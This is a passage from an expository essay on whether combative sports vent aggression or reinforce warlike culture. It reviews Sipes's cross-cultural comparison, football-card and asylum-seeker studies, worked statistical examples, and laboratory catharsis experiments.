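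The 54 groups without good descriptions might or might not have played such games. Scalise Sugiyama told Dolan that early ethnographers may not have written about them. So the study shows that rough team games were widespread among hunter-gatherers, but not how common they were.

The overlap in movements is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers looked only for contact games played in teams, and it is hard to play one without running, dodging or grabbing somebody. A stronger test would check whether these games share more movements with raiding than with hunting, which also involves running and throwing. Scalise Sugiyama accepts that the movements did not evolve for war, but claims that people evolved a desire to use them in teams against other teams. Kniffin and Scalise Sugiyama leave open whether such play is an adaptation or a by-product of abilities that evolved for other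 purposes.

The researchers also did not compare warlike hunter-gatherers with peaceful ones, or good players with poor ones. If the games are practice for raiding, peoples who raid more should play them more, and the best players should make the best raiders. If people have evolved to enjoy such games, they will also keep playing them long after raiding ends. A peaceful country with many rugby clubs would then not be evidence against the theory that rugby descends from training for war, or evidence that rugby keeps the peace.

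### Peoples who avoid competition

If combative practices support one another, peaceful societies should have few of them. In *Cooperation and competition in peaceful societies* (1997), Bonta reviewed the anthropological literature on nonviolent societies and concluded that most base their peaceful outlook on cooperation and oppose competition. This opposition is broader than the culture-pattern model requires, because not all competition is combative.

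Peaceful Societies, a University of North Carolina at Greensboro website about such peoples, notes that ethnographers often describe their children as never playing competitive games. In some of these societies, people mostly go their own way and neither compete nor cooperate much.

This is limited evidence about cause. Bonta selected societies for being peaceful, so his review cannot show how many violent societies also discourage competition. Peaceful peoples also differ from others in more than their games. *Conflict Resolution Among Peaceful Societies* (Bonta, 1996), an earlier study of 24 such peoples, found that they settle disputes in much the same ways as other small societies but have a different view of the world, in which peacefulness is central. *Peaceful societies prohibit violence* (Bonta, 2013) traced many of their commitments to religion and myth. A people who believe that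 violence is sacrilege may avoid both war and wrestling for that reason, so the lack of wrestling need not have contributed to the peace.

Bonta also reports that many peaceful societies, though affectionate, raise children to be hesitant and fearful about other people's intentions, which he thinks helps the children absorb nonviolence. The Embers, by contrast, found that societies which teach children to mistrust others fight more wars. The two kinds of fear may not be the same, since the Embers' measure included warning children about witches and telling them not to visit neighbours. Still, a supporter of the culture-pattern model could use children's fear to explain either peace or war.

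### Civil war and yellow cards

In *Civil War Exposure and Violence* (2011), Miguel, Saiegh and Satyanath asked whether professional football players from countries with more civil war commit more violent fouls. Societies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what makes one more violent than another, but football lets researchers compare people from many countries under the same rules.

The study used records from the top English, French, German, Italian and Spanish leagues and from the Champions League, a competition between leading European clubs, for the 2004–05 and 2005–06 seasons. The records covered 5,035 player-seasons (one player in one competition for one season) by men from 70 countries. The study measured violence by counting yellow cards, which referees show as a warning after a serious offence. Players can also get one for wasting time, but nearly three quarters of those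 in Italy and close to two thirds of those in the Champions League were for violent fouls. It measured exposure to war by counting the years between 1980 and 2005 in which the player's country had a civil war.

Their statistical model adjusted for a player's age, position, games played, goals, market value, league and the part of the world he came from. It therefore compared a Senegalese player mainly with other Africans, which reduces the risk that referees' racial bias explains the result. Each additional year of civil war went with about 0.8 percent more yellow cards (a coefficient of 0.0076), and a one-standard-deviation increase, between four and five years of war, went with 3.6 percent more. With an average of 2.43 cards per player-season, that is roughly one extra card every eleven seasons, slightly more than the effect of being two years older.

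Red cards, which send a player off, showed a similar but less certain pattern. Goals were unrelated to civil war, which suggests that the pattern in cards did not simply reflect a general difference in how these men played.

The result depends partly on a few players. Colombia and Israel each had 26 years of civil war on this measure, and their players averaged nearly five yellow cards a season, but Colombians accounted for only 19 player-seasons and Israelis for 5. Without Colombia, the coefficient falls to 0.0063 and is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. But it grows when the wealthy OECD countries are left out as well, so Colombia alone does not explain the pattern.

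A country's years of war are also a crude measure of what a player lived through. England counts as having had 13 years of civil war, presumably because of the conflict in Northern Ireland, which most English players would have known from television. Players from Northern Ireland averaged one yellow card a season, though that average comes from only 12 player-seasons. Peru had 19 years of war, and its players averaged 1.38 cards.

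The researchers also counted wars before and after each player's birth separately, to test whether players were affected by wars in their own lifetimes or by an older tolerance of violence in their countries. Wars after birth seemed to matter more, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out equal effects (p = .36). They also found no clear sign that the effect faded as players spent longer in Europe, as it might if they gradually learned the habits of calmer countries.

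*The Violent Legacy of Conflict* (Couttenier, Petrencu and colleagues, 2019) better separates the effects of war from those of national culture. It compares male asylum seekers in Switzerland who had lived through civil war or mass killing before age 12 with others of the same nationality, such as men born after the fighting ended. Swiss authorities assign asylum seekers to regions by quota, so violent men could not choose to settle where crime was easier. Men exposed as children were 35 percent more prone to violent crime than the average asylum seeker. The researchers found no such effect for property crime or among women.

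Because these men shared a nationality, an inherited national culture cannot easily explain why some were more violent. War in childhood seems to have mattered, though the cause could be trauma, poverty or lost schooling rather than learned aggression. Exposure to war raised violent crime against Swiss people by 41 percent and against the men's own compatriots by 114 percent. This difference is evidence against a general habit of violence and fits lasting hostility between groups that had fought each other. The effect was about two thirds smaller in regions that let asylum seekers look for work quickly and helped them find it. Those regions may have differed in other ways, but the finding suggests that the effect of war on behaviour is not fixed for life.

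### Explaining too much

Defenders of the culture-pattern model, like those of its rival, can explain away unwelcome results, because "culture" can mean almost anything people do or believe. They can say that the men of a warlike people without combative sports get enough practice in war, or that a peaceful people's wrestling is a relic of a warlike past.

The football study's explanation changed while its result stayed the same. In an earlier version, *National Cultures and Soccer Violence*, Miguel, Saiegh and Satyanath (2008) presented the link between civil war and cards as evidence about a society's culture. In the abstract, reprinted on the political science site Good Authority, they say that they "isolate cultures of violence". Three years later, they said that they had isolated the effect of exposure to civil war. Either explanation may be right. If players bring an old culture with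 them, peace at home will take a long time to change how they tackle. If they are reacting to a war they lived through, players born after it should be calmer.

Researchers can test the model if they say in advance which value should affect which behaviour. The economist Alain Schläpfer did this with revenge. According to *Player Retaliation and Referee Sanctioning in Association Football*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, he studied 230,113 fouls in nine top leagues between 2016 and 2019. He measured how prominent revenge is in each country's folklore, for instance in tales of animals that avenge their friends, and checked whether a player who had been fouled later fouled the same opponent.

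Players from countries with more revenge in their folklore retaliated more often, but they did not commit more fouls overall. Violence in a country's folklore did not predict retaliation. These players seem to have learned a rule that one should avenge an injury, rather than a general taste for violence. That is good evidence for cultural learning but poor evidence for the broad version of the culture-pattern model, in which one kind of combat encourages all the others.

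Almost any result can seem to fit the model if no prediction was made in advance. Icelandic players had the highest rate of retaliation, at 31 percent. This could be taken as an exception to the model because Iceland has no army, or as confirmation because its medieval sagas are full of blood feuds.

### If war comes first

Most of this evidence concerns war's effect on other kinds of violence, but war also affects children's games. *Playing Ludomotor Activities in Lleida During the Spanish Civil War* classified 102 games and other physical activities that children played in the Catalan city during the war, and about half had a warlike theme. Most of the warlike ones were make-believe without fixed rules, so a study that counted only organized sports would have missed them. Without a similar list from before the war, it is unclear how much of this play was new.

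None of these studies tests whether combative sport causes war, which a government would need to know before banning such sport to prevent war. Suppose a warlike kingdom outlaws wrestling. If its people wrestle because they admire warriors, and admire warriors because they are often at war, then wrestling is a result of the wars and banning it would not stop them. If they wrestle to prepare for battle, the ban may give the kingdom worse soldiers without making its neighbours less hostile, and they might attack sooner. The ban would reduce war only if wrestling made people more willing to fight wars or made their rulers more willing to start them.

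The positive correlation between war and combative sport that Sipes looked for would be compatible with all three cases. The Embers based their policy advice on what they took to be the causes of war. They recommended international disaster relief, so that people would have less reason to fight over food they fear losing, and support for political systems in which more people take part.

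## Sipes's study of war and sport, and later cross-cultural tests

Anyone free to choose examples can find support for either model. John Horgan, writing in Scientific American, found support for both in Airsoft, a war game he had played in the woods. Airsoft began in Japan, which has had a pacifist constitution since the Second World War and has outlawed gun ownership. Some players told Horgan that Japanese men love the game because they can't fight in a real war, which fits the drive-discharge model. But many American players are soldiers or veterans. Horgan's commander in the game had served in Afghanistan and Iraq, then come home and played at war for fun, which fits the culture-pattern model.

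Richard Sipes tried to go beyond such examples by comparing a set of warlike and peaceful societies. His article appeared in *American Anthropologist* in February 1973.

### The comparison of societies

Sipes drew opposite advice from the two models, according to Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1973*, a collection of students' summaries of that year's articles. A society can make war less likely by encouraging combative sports if the drive-discharge model is right, or by cutting back on them if the culture-pattern model is right.

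Sipes compared 20 societies, and the result went against the drive-discharge model. Warlike peoples, such as the Aztecs and the Plains Indians, were more likely to play rough contact sports. Peaceful peoples were hard to find, but Sipes wrote, in a passage Horgan quotes, that "where war is relatively rare combative sports tend to be absent." He concluded that war and combative sports belong to the same broad culture pattern and are not alternative ways of releasing tension.

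A defender of the drive-discharge model could reply that peaceful peoples have outlets that a count of combative sports misses. Heelas gives the example of the Utku, an Inuit people whose society he calls nonaggressive. They beat their dogs, and he thinks a need for catharsis explains it. If every peaceful people had an outlet of this kind, Sipes's result would barely test the model.

But other violent practices also tend to accompany war instead of replacing it. In *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*, Carol and Melvin Ember list several that researchers have found more often in societies with more war: belief in malevolent magic, wife-beating and severe physical punishment for crimes. Societies with more feuding or fighting among their own people also generally fight outsiders more. If a wrestling match can release stored aggression, a curse or a beating should too, so a defender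 of the drive-discharge model has to explain why none of these seems to replace war.

Some peaceful peoples may not need an outlet. Heelas argues that among the Semai of Malaysia, cultural rules turn frustration into fear. The anger that an outlet is supposed to release would then never arise.

The societies in such comparisons also differ greatly in size. The Aztecs had an empire, whereas half the societies that anthropologists have described had no political unit larger than a single band or village when first described. In a village, the men who wrestle may also decide whether to raid, so wrestling might affect raiding through their moods, but an Aztec ruler could go to war regardless of how the ball players felt.

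### How much twenty societies can show

A sample of 20 is small, so the result can depend heavily on a few judgments. Suppose a researcher studies ten warlike and ten peaceful societies and finds combative sports in nine of the warlike societies and two of the peaceful ones.

| | Combative sports | No combative sports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warlike | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

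The usual correlation for two yes-or-no measures is phi. To find it, multiply the two cells that fit the pattern (9 and 8), subtract the product of the two that do not (1 and 2), and divide by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

phi = (9 × 8 − 1 × 2) ÷ √(10 × 10 × 11 × 9) = 70 ÷ 99.5 = 0.70

That is a strong correlation. An exact test gives the probability of one at least this strong, in the predicted direction, if sport and war were unrelated. Eleven of the 20 societies have combative sports, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which eleven. Only 460 of those choices put nine or more in the warlike group, so the probability is 460 ÷ 167,960, or about 0.003.

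Suppose the researcher misclassified one society in each group. Perhaps an ethnographer mistook a warlike people's dance for a wrestling match, and nobody noticed that a peaceful people boxed.

| Societies with combative sports | Phi | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 warlike, 2 of 10 peaceful | 0.70 | 0.003 |
| 8 of 10 warlike, 3 of 10 peaceful | 0.50 | 0.035 |
| 7 of 10 warlike, 4 of 10 peaceful | 0.30 | 0.18 |

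Changing two of the 20 cases makes the result borderline. The p-value is still below the usual 0.05 cutoff if the researcher predicted the direction, but a two-sided test doubles it to 0.07. After two more changes, chance could easily have produced the difference.

A small study with a strong result can still be useful. Random coding mistakes tend to blur real patterns, so they are more likely to hide a link than to create a false one. Mistakes influenced by the result the researcher expects are more worrying. For example, a coder who knows that a people is warlike may be more likely to call its games combative. The Embers reduced this risk in their work on homicide by using coders who did not know the hypotheses.

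Sampling equal numbers of warlike and peaceful societies also overrepresents peaceful ones. The Embers found that fewer than 10 percent of unpacified societies had no war or only rare war. About 9 percent fought once every three to ten years, another 9 percent about every two years, and more than 70 percent every year, seasonally or constantly.

If the rates from the first table held across 1,000 societies, 900 of them warlike and 100 peaceful, combative sports would exist in 810 of the warlike societies and 20 of the peaceful ones. Of the 170 societies without such sports, 90 would be warlike. A society without combative sports was almost certainly peaceful in the balanced sample, but in this more realistic population it would be slightly more likely to be warlike than peaceful. Phi would also fall to 0.56, even though the rates are the same.

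### How a working outlet can look harmful

Even across thousands of perfectly coded societies, war and sport could be correlated because some societies have more to make them aggressive than others. Hostile neighbours or hunger, for instance, could increase both.

Call such pressures provocation, and suppose it is 2 in one society and 10 in another. People who are provoked more look for more outlets, so let outlets be half of provocation. Suppose too that outlets work exactly as Lorenz hoped and that each unit prevents 0.4 units of war:

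war = provocation − 0.4 × outlets

| | Calm society | Provoked society |
|---|---|---|
| Provocation | 2 | 10 |
| Outlets | 1 | 5 |
| War if there were no outlets | 2 | 10 |
| War with the outlets | 1.6 | 8 |

The society with more outlets has five times as much war. A researcher who measured only outlets and war would find that each extra unit of outlets goes with 1.6 more units of war, and might recommend closing the wrestling grounds. Closing them in the provoked society would raise war from 8 to 10.

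The drive-discharge model can therefore still be true despite Sipes's result if societies differ enough in provocation. But it then no longer predicts that warlike societies will have fewer combative sports, which was the main prediction that comparing societies could test. Outlets must also be too weak to offset the differences in provocation between societies. In the example, all the wrestling in the provoked society removes only a fifth of its war.

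To find out whether outlets reduce war, a researcher would need societies that face the same provocation but have different levels of outlets. Suppose a third society also has a provocation of 10 but only 2 units of outlets, perhaps because missionaries discouraged wrestling. Its war level is 9.2, compared with 8 in the society that wrestles more, and this difference shows the benefit of wrestling. If outlets always rose exactly with provocation, no such pair would exist, and comparing societies could not separate the effect of outlets from the effect of provocation.

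### The United States over time

In the same 1973 article, Sipes also followed war and sport in the United States over time. Comparing a society with itself holds much of its character constant.

Accounts of his findings conflict. According to Public Anthropology's summary, war and sports had "no functional relationship across time". Horgan writes that Sipes "later reported" that contact sports such as boxing, hockey and football become more popular when nations are at war and less popular in peace. Horgan may have meant Sipes's 1975 publication on the subject, but the American test dates from 1973. Neither account shows the wartime decline in combative sport that the drive-discharge model predicts, and only Horgan's shows the rise that the culture-pattern model predicts.

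Following one country over time removes the influence of factors that stay the same, such as its geography or, over a few years, the way its parents raise boys, but not the influence of factors that change. Applying the formula from the previous example to one country at different times shows how much uncertainty this leaves.

| Period | Provocation | Outlets | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 5 | 8 |
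| Outlets double, provocation unchanged | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Outlets double, provocation rises a little | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Outlets double, provocation rises a lot | 15 | 10 | 11 |

Outlets prevent the same amount of war per unit in every row, yet a historian comparing the first period with one of the others could find that war fell, stayed the same or rose as outlets grew. Provocation changes between peace and war. The attack on Pearl Harbor, for example, made Americans angrier and took them to war within days. A finding of no relationship over time could therefore mean either that outlets have no effect or that a change in provocation hid their effect.

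All the same, a null result is harder on the drive-discharge model than on its rival. A store of aggression that fills over days or weeks should respond quickly when people find a new way to empty it, so a war lasting several years is ample time for the effect to show. Values may take a generation to change. A supporter of the culture-pattern model can reasonably say that Americans did not become a different people in 1941 and again in 1945, and that a comparison of wartime with peacetime is too short to test the theory. (This defence is not available to someone who also cites Horgan's wartime rise as evidence for the model.)

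Defenders of the drive-discharge model also have a reasonable reply. Most Americans did not fight in their country's wars. If only combat releases aggression, the spectators at football games had released none, and their interest in the sport should not be expected to fall. But that would make war a poor outlet for a nation, and it is then hard to see how a football match between 22 men could be a good one.

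A study of one country also has fewer cases than it seems to. Between 1900 and 1973 the United States fought four large wars (the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam). Fifty years of attendance figures are not fifty independent tests, because the years within a war share the same rationing, draft and newspapers. Long trends also make the effect of war harder to isolate. Television made professional football much more popular in the decades that included Korea and Vietnam, and it would have done so without either war.

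The Embers cite the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, who found that violent crime in the United States surged in the 1860s and 1870s, during and after the Civil War, and again after each world war and during the Vietnam War. This fits the post-war rise in homicide that Archer and Gartner found across nations. Other causes may explain part of the pattern, since soldiers come home young, armed and out of work, and the Vietnam War coincided with an unusually large generation of young men.

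This kind of test would be stronger with more countries. Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017) describes research that uses more countries and compares their disputes before and after football's World Cup.

### Related societies and doubtful peace

Statistical tests such as the one for the 20 societies assume that each case is independent, but societies often copy their neighbours and descend from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. For example, the peoples of the Great Plains traded, intermarried and learned from one another, so a researcher who entered several of them as separate cases might be counting one tradition several times.

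Counting related societies as independent cases can make the evidence for a correlation look stronger than it is. Suppose that eight of ten warlike societies have combative sports and two of ten peaceful ones do. Phi is 0.60 and the one-tailed p is about 0.012. But if the 20 societies are really ten pairs of close relatives, and each pair shares both its habits of war and its games, there are only ten independent cases. Four of the five warlike cases have combative sports, as does one of the five peaceful ones. Phi is still 0.60, but p rises to 0.10, so there is much less evidence that the pattern is more than chance.

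Researchers deal with this by spreading their samples out. Fog (2017), in *Statistical Testing of Regality Theory*, used the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a database of 186 non-industrial societies that George Murdock and Douglas White chose to be as independent as possible. Another sample, from an ethnographic archive called the Human Relations Area Files, has one well-described culture from each of 60 regions of the world. Neither sample fully removes the problem, because no society is completely isolated.

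Some societies classed as peaceful may not have been peaceful by choice. According to the website culture-of-peace.info, observers described at least half the peoples on one list of societies without war at a time when war was impractical for them, because they lived in extreme environments, were widely scattered, or had been pacified by outside forces. Historical accounts describe warfare among two of these peoples, the !Kung San of southern Africa and the Mbuti of central Africa, in earlier times when they were more numerous and less scattered, or not yet subjugated. The Embers generally left pacified societies out of their search for the causes of war because the low warfare figures for such societies are misleading.

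It is hard to predict which way such cases would bias a study like Sipes's. In the first table, two of the ten peaceful societies have combative sports. If three of the eight without such sports had been warlike until a colonial army arrived, moving them to the warlike group would reduce phi from 0.70 to 0.39 and raise p to about 0.10. If instead the two with combative sports were the pacified ones, and had kept their wrestling after losing their wars, moving them would raise phi to 0.90.

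If the men of a pacified people still wrestle, but wrestled just as much when they were raiding, then wrestling did not replace war. Data from a single point in time cannot show how much they wrestled before, so such a society can appear to support the drive-discharge model because it has sport and no war.

### Deciding what counts

Measuring sport is no simpler than measuring peace. Kniffin and Scalise Sugiyama note that Sipes and later researchers define combative play differently. Garry Chick and John Loy's definition includes any openly warlike sport. Deaner and Smith (2012), in *Sex Differences in Sports Across 50 Societies*, classed wrestling and boxing as combat sports but put archery and spear-throwing under hunting. A people whose young men compete at throwing war spears might therefore have a combative sport by Chick and Loy's definition but not by Deaner and Smith's.

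Mock battles are another borderline case. Following Chick and Loy, Deaner and Smith classified combat-like activities with no way of deciding a winner as sham combats rather than games, and so did not count them as sports. They found only four sham combats and one duel in their sample. But mock battles are at least as relevant to the dispute between the two models as wrestling matches are, because they rehearse fighting and should release any aggression that fighting releases.

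Mismatched dates can also mislead. Deaner and Smith included information from every period in the archive, which suited their purpose of comparing men's and women's sports. They point out that some of the results look odd, such as baseball among the Copper Inuit of the Canadian Arctic. A study of war and sport needs evidence on both from the same period. If it combined an 1850 account of a people's raids with a 1950 account of their games, it might attribute to the warriors a sport that their people adopted only later.

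Another problem is how to interpret omissions. If an ethnographer does not mention wrestling, the society may not have practiced it, or the ethnographer may have been more interested in other subjects. Fog suspected that coders of the 186-society database had often entered "data not available" when a practice was actually absent. For example, a society that fights no battles has no battle leaders, yet coders tended to record that information as missing. Fog tested whether the gaps were related to the societies' other traits, which random gaps would not be, and found a clear relationship for several variables (p < 0.001).

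Counting unreported sports as absent could create a correlation where there is none. Suppose there are ten warlike and ten peaceful societies, and eight in each group have combative sports. Ethnographers living among warriors report all eight because they are thinking about fighting, while those living among peaceful peoples report only four. The published record would then give a phi of 0.41 between war and combative sport, due entirely to what the ethnographers chose to write down.

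Deaner and Smith had a similar concern, that ethnographers might have paid more attention to men. To check, they recorded not only sports but also other games and children's amusements such as hide-and-seek. If male bias in the reporting explained the results, the gap between the sexes should have been about the same for all of these activities. A study of war could use the same check. If ethnographers of warlike peoples report more wrestling but also more dice and hide-and-seek, they may only have been more thorough.

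Another difficulty is that a correlation needs variation, so a practice that nearly all peoples share can't explain much about why some fight more than others. Most of the well-described hunter-gatherer groups in the 2018 study played rough team games, and *Researchers analyze how competitive team sports shaped the physical and psychological skills* (2018) quotes Scalise Sugiyama, who thinks the motivation to play them is universal. It would be more useful to know how often each group plays and how roughly.

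Scalise Sugiyama also suggests that the games let people judge how formidable and committed their own side is and, when they play their neighbours, the other side too. People with dangerous neighbours would then have a particular reason to play, so combative games and war could occur together even if the games had no effect on anyone's aggression.

### Later tests

In 1975 Sipes moved from correlation toward cause in a chapter called "War, Combative Sports, and Aggression: A Preliminary Causal Model of Cultural Patterning," published in a volume on the causes of war. Calling the model preliminary was sensible, because his 1973 comparison could show that the parts of the pattern occur together, but a causal model also has to specify which part changes first. Also in 1975, Sipes and Robertson published work that the Embers cite for the links between war and both malevolent magic and harsh punishment.

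The most direct re-examination was Chick, Loy and Andrew Miracle's 1997 paper "Combative Sport and Warfare: A Reappraisal of the Spillover and Catharsis Hypotheses", which uses "spillover" for the culture-pattern model. They linked combative games to homicide as well as to war. The Embers cite the paper alongside Sipes for the link with war, as do Deaner and Smith.

Homicide is a useful addition to the test because, unlike war, it does not depend on the decisions of elders or kings, who may have their own reasons to fight. Societies with more combative games have more homicide. If the games drained aggression from the men who played them, these societies should have less, and the benefit should be easiest to see in killings within the community. The finding is also hard to explain if combative games are only practice for war, since practice would make men better raiders but would not lead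 them to murder more often. Upbringing could explain it if war leads parents to train their sons to be tough, as the Embers argue, and this toughness makes the sons more likely both to play combative games and to kill.

Chick and Loy took up that possibility in 2001, arguing that combative sports play a significant part in teaching the aggressive values that go with warfare. On this account, wrestling matches help teach boys those values and need not have any effect of their own on grown men. Deaner and Smith's results fit this account in one respect, since combat sports in their sample were almost exclusively male, as war usually is. Evolved sex differences, which Deaner and Smith favour as an explanation, would also explain that pattern.

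Deaner and Smith cite Schlegel and Herbert (1989) on this point, though Alice Schlegel and Herbert Barry, who coded adolescence across many societies, would be natural collaborators on a larger test.

That is almost certainly the same pair, with Barry's first name in place of his surname. Their study covered the 186 societies of the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample and found competitive games for adolescent boys in 60 percent of them and for girls in 30 percent. Deaner and Smith cite it as further evidence that combative games are associated with war, but note that it did not distinguish sports from games of chance or strategy. Any link it found with war therefore concerns competitive games in general.

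Social complexity might explain a link that broad. Deaner and Smith cite several studies in which more complex societies had more games of strategy, and Fog cites a review of wars throughout history that linked war to both large civilizations and games of chance and strategy. The games are unlikely to have caused the wars. Large, stratified societies may have more of everything, including armies and board games. Researchers studying combative sport need to rule this out before attributing a link with war to the sport itself.

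Fog's own analysis bears on whether violence forms a single pattern. He applied factor analysis, which sorts measures into groups that rise and fall together, to 91 variables, none of them about sport, from the 186 societies. When he filled gaps in the data with average values, war fell into one group and homicide and assault into another. War was tied most closely to the prestige of warriors, rewards for killing enemies and the value people placed on war. When he filled the gaps by a different method, the two groups merged. Fog thinks the first method is probably more accurate but draws no firm conclusion. If the first method is more accurate, a culture that honours warriors is not necessarily one in which people attack their neighbours, and Sipes's "strain toward consistency" is weaker than the phrase implies.

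The same 186 societies could support a much better test of the drive-discharge model than a simple correlation. The Embers rated how often each society fought on a five-point scale, so the test would not have to rely on the few that never fought. They also rated the threat from weather and pests, their best predictor of war, which could stand in for at least part of the provocation in the earlier example. Coders unaware of the hypothesis could add ratings of how often and how roughly each society played combative sports at the time of those wars. If outlets work, societies with rougher sports should fight less often than others under equal threat.

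## Laboratory tests of venting and retaliation

Societies face different amounts of provocation, so it is hard to tell from comparing them whether outlets reduce aggression. In a laboratory, a psychologist can insult every participant in the same way and then choose at random who gets an outlet. If the groups are large and one later does more harm than the other, the outlet is the likely cause of the difference.

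### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow a design that Heelas outlines. An actor posing as another volunteer annoys the participant. Some participants then get a chance to hurt the annoyer, while others wait, which shows how much anger fades by itself. Everyone then gets a chance to hurt the annoyer, often with what they believe are electric shocks. The drive-discharge model predicts that participants who have already hurt the annoyer will do less harm at this stage than those who waited, because they have released some of their stored aggression. The culture-pattern model predicts that they will do more, because they have practised and nobody has objected.

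Psychologists can vary the outlet to find out what kind works. Brown (2025), in *Catharsis And Aggression*, varied the victim. After a man or woman had annoyed them, some of the 80 participants could act aggressively toward that person, some toward another person of the same sex, and some toward a person of the opposite sex. A control group had no chance to act aggressively. If an attack simply uses up stored energy, the choice of victim should make little difference.

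Other psychologists tested venting without a victim. Bushman's *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002) describes one of the first such experiments, which R. H. Hornberger published in 1959. After being insulted, half the participants pounded nails for ten minutes and the other half did not. Those who had pounded nails were then more hostile toward the person who had insulted them.

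### Blood pressure after retaliation

Retaliation seems to calm the body. In the early 1960s the American psychologist Jack Hokanson and his colleagues harassed volunteers until their blood pressure rose. The volunteers' blood pressure fell faster if they could then shock the person who had harassed them.

Attacking a substitute worked less well than attacking the person responsible for the frustration. In a thesis at Michigan State University, Gambaro found that diastolic pressure, the lower figure in a blood pressure reading, fell more in people who had shocked the person who frustrated them than in people who had expressed nothing. Indirect expression had no clear advantage over expressing nothing. People who felt little guilt about aggression recovered more than guilt-prone people, whether or not they had expressed their anger.

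Russell Geen and Michael Quanty reviewed the evidence in 1977. According to Bushman's summary, they concluded that venting can lower arousal, but only if people attack the person who provoked them and believe that this person will not hit back. This is a serious problem for the idea that sport calms people down, because a boxer's opponent is usually not the person who made him angry, and the opponent hits back.

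Hokanson himself came to doubt that the fall in arousal was a natural result of aggression. In experiments published in 1968, he let people answer a partner's shock with either a shock or a friendly response. Men calmed down faster after shocking the partner, but women calmed down faster after being friendly. He then arranged for the partner to reward women for shocks and men for friendliness, and the pattern reversed. People had apparently learned to relax after whatever response usually ended the trouble. An innate need to discharge aggression would not explain why friendliness calmed anyone, or why a short period of rewards could change which response was calming.

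More recently, Verona and Sullivan also found a sign of calming, reporting in 2008 that heart rates fell after people responded aggressively. But a calmer person can still be willing to do harm, and Krahé, who cites this finding in *Keep Out! Why the “Anger Room” Is Not a Good Place*, argues against businesses that charge people to smash things.

### Fewer shocks, or more

Experiments that measured harm gave conflicting results. In 1972 Doob and Wood had an actor annoy some of their participants. Participants then shocked him, watched the experimenter shock him, or did neither. When they later got a chance to shock him, annoyed participants who had already hurt him or seen him hurt gave fewer shocks than those who had done neither. The same year, Vladimir Konečni and Doob reported that annoyed people also gave the person who annoyed them fewer shocks after shocking somebody else. This is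 about the best evidence for the drive-discharge model, because it suggests that hurting one person can substitute for hurting another.

In a 1975 experiment by Russell Geen, David Stonner and Gary Shope, retaliation increased later aggression rather than reducing it. Men who had been attacked and then shocked their attacker gave him stronger shocks at the next opportunity than men who had not had that first chance. The blood pressure of the men who had retaliated had fallen, so they were calmer but more aggressive. They also reported feeling less restrained.

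Geen and his colleagues thought restraint could explain the earlier results. According to Heelas, they pointed out that Doob and Wood's experiment involved women and gave angry people a very powerful weapon, electric shocks. After using it, participants might have held back out of guilt or fear. On this view, hurting someone makes people more aggressive unless it also makes them ashamed. Geen's group had tried to design an experiment that gave participants little to be ashamed of.

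Konečni and Ebbe Ebbesen replied by designing experiments that gave people little reason to hold back. This approach could settle the matter if psychologists could be sure they had removed all guilt. Heelas, who believes catharsis sometimes occurs, accepts that such certainty is hard to get and that the question therefore remains open. But he thinks a person who has satisfied an urge to attack has lost one important reason for attacking.

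Guilt cannot easily explain why watching the experimenter shock the annoyer reduced aggression, since those participants had done nothing wrong. They may have felt sorry for the annoyer or thought he had got what he deserved. Someone who thinks an insult deserves ten shocks has reason to give fewer after the annoyer has already received some, even if there is no store of aggression to discharge.

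Whether an early chance to retaliate seems to reduce aggression can depend on which shocks an experiment counts. Suppose people who had to wait give their annoyer 10 shocks in the final round, while people who had an earlier chance give 7 shocks then and 6 in the final round. Comparing only the final round, 6 shocks against 10 looks like catharsis. But the second group has given 13 shocks in total, 3 more than the first. For anyone who wants less violence, an outlet with a real victim is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

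Heelas reports that in Konečni and Ebbesen's work, people who had said they disliked an annoying actor felt they had to say so again five minutes later, whatever they thought of him by then. Hostility can therefore persist after people's anger has gone, because they want to appear consistent.

### Hitting a punching bag

Having angry people hit a punching bag hurts nobody, which avoids questions about guilt and about the harm done in the middle step. In 1999 Brad Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Angela Stack used a punching bag to test whether venting works for people who believe in it. If expecting relief is enough to produce it, believers should benefit even if there is no stored aggression to release.

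In the first experiment, 360 students read a made-up news report that either recommended or discouraged venting. Half of them also received insulting criticism of an essay they had written. Angry students who had read that venting works were the most eager to hit a punching bag. In a second experiment, 700 students had the chance to hit a punching bag before researchers measured their aggression. Students who had read in favour of venting and then hit the bag were more aggressive than students who had read against it, so believing in venting did not make it work.

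The experiment measured aggression through a competition to press a button quickly. The winner of each round chose the volume and length of a noise blast for the loser. Some students thought their opponent was the person who had insulted them, and others thought it was someone else. Colburn (1999) says in the Washington Post report *"Blowing Off Steam" May Not Reduce Anger* that students who had hit the bag for two minutes tended to give louder and longer blasts.

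Bushman then asked whether it matters what people think about while they punch. He had 300 men and 300 women write an essay on abortion, and each received very low marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" from a fictitious critic. One third of the students put on boxing gloves and hit a 70-pound bag while thinking about the critic, whose supposed photograph was on a screen. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit and looking at a picture of someone exercising. The rest sat quietly for two minutes.

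Afterward the students rated their anger and played the noise game for 25 rounds. The aggression score in the table combines the loudness and duration of the noise, and a score of zero is about the average for all the students.

| Group of 200 students | Average anger (15 to 75) | Average aggression score |
|---|---|---|
| Sat quietly | 26.25 | −0.21 |
| Hit the bag, thought about fitness | 27.32 | 0.01 |
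| Hit the bag, thought about the critic | 29.78 | 0.21 |

Students who hit the bag while thinking about the critic were angrier and more aggressive than those who sat quietly, by about 0.3 standard deviations on each measure. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 62 percent of those who hit the bag were more aggressive than the average student who sat quietly. Hitting the bag did not improve their mood, and one man became so angry that he punched a hole in the laboratory wall.

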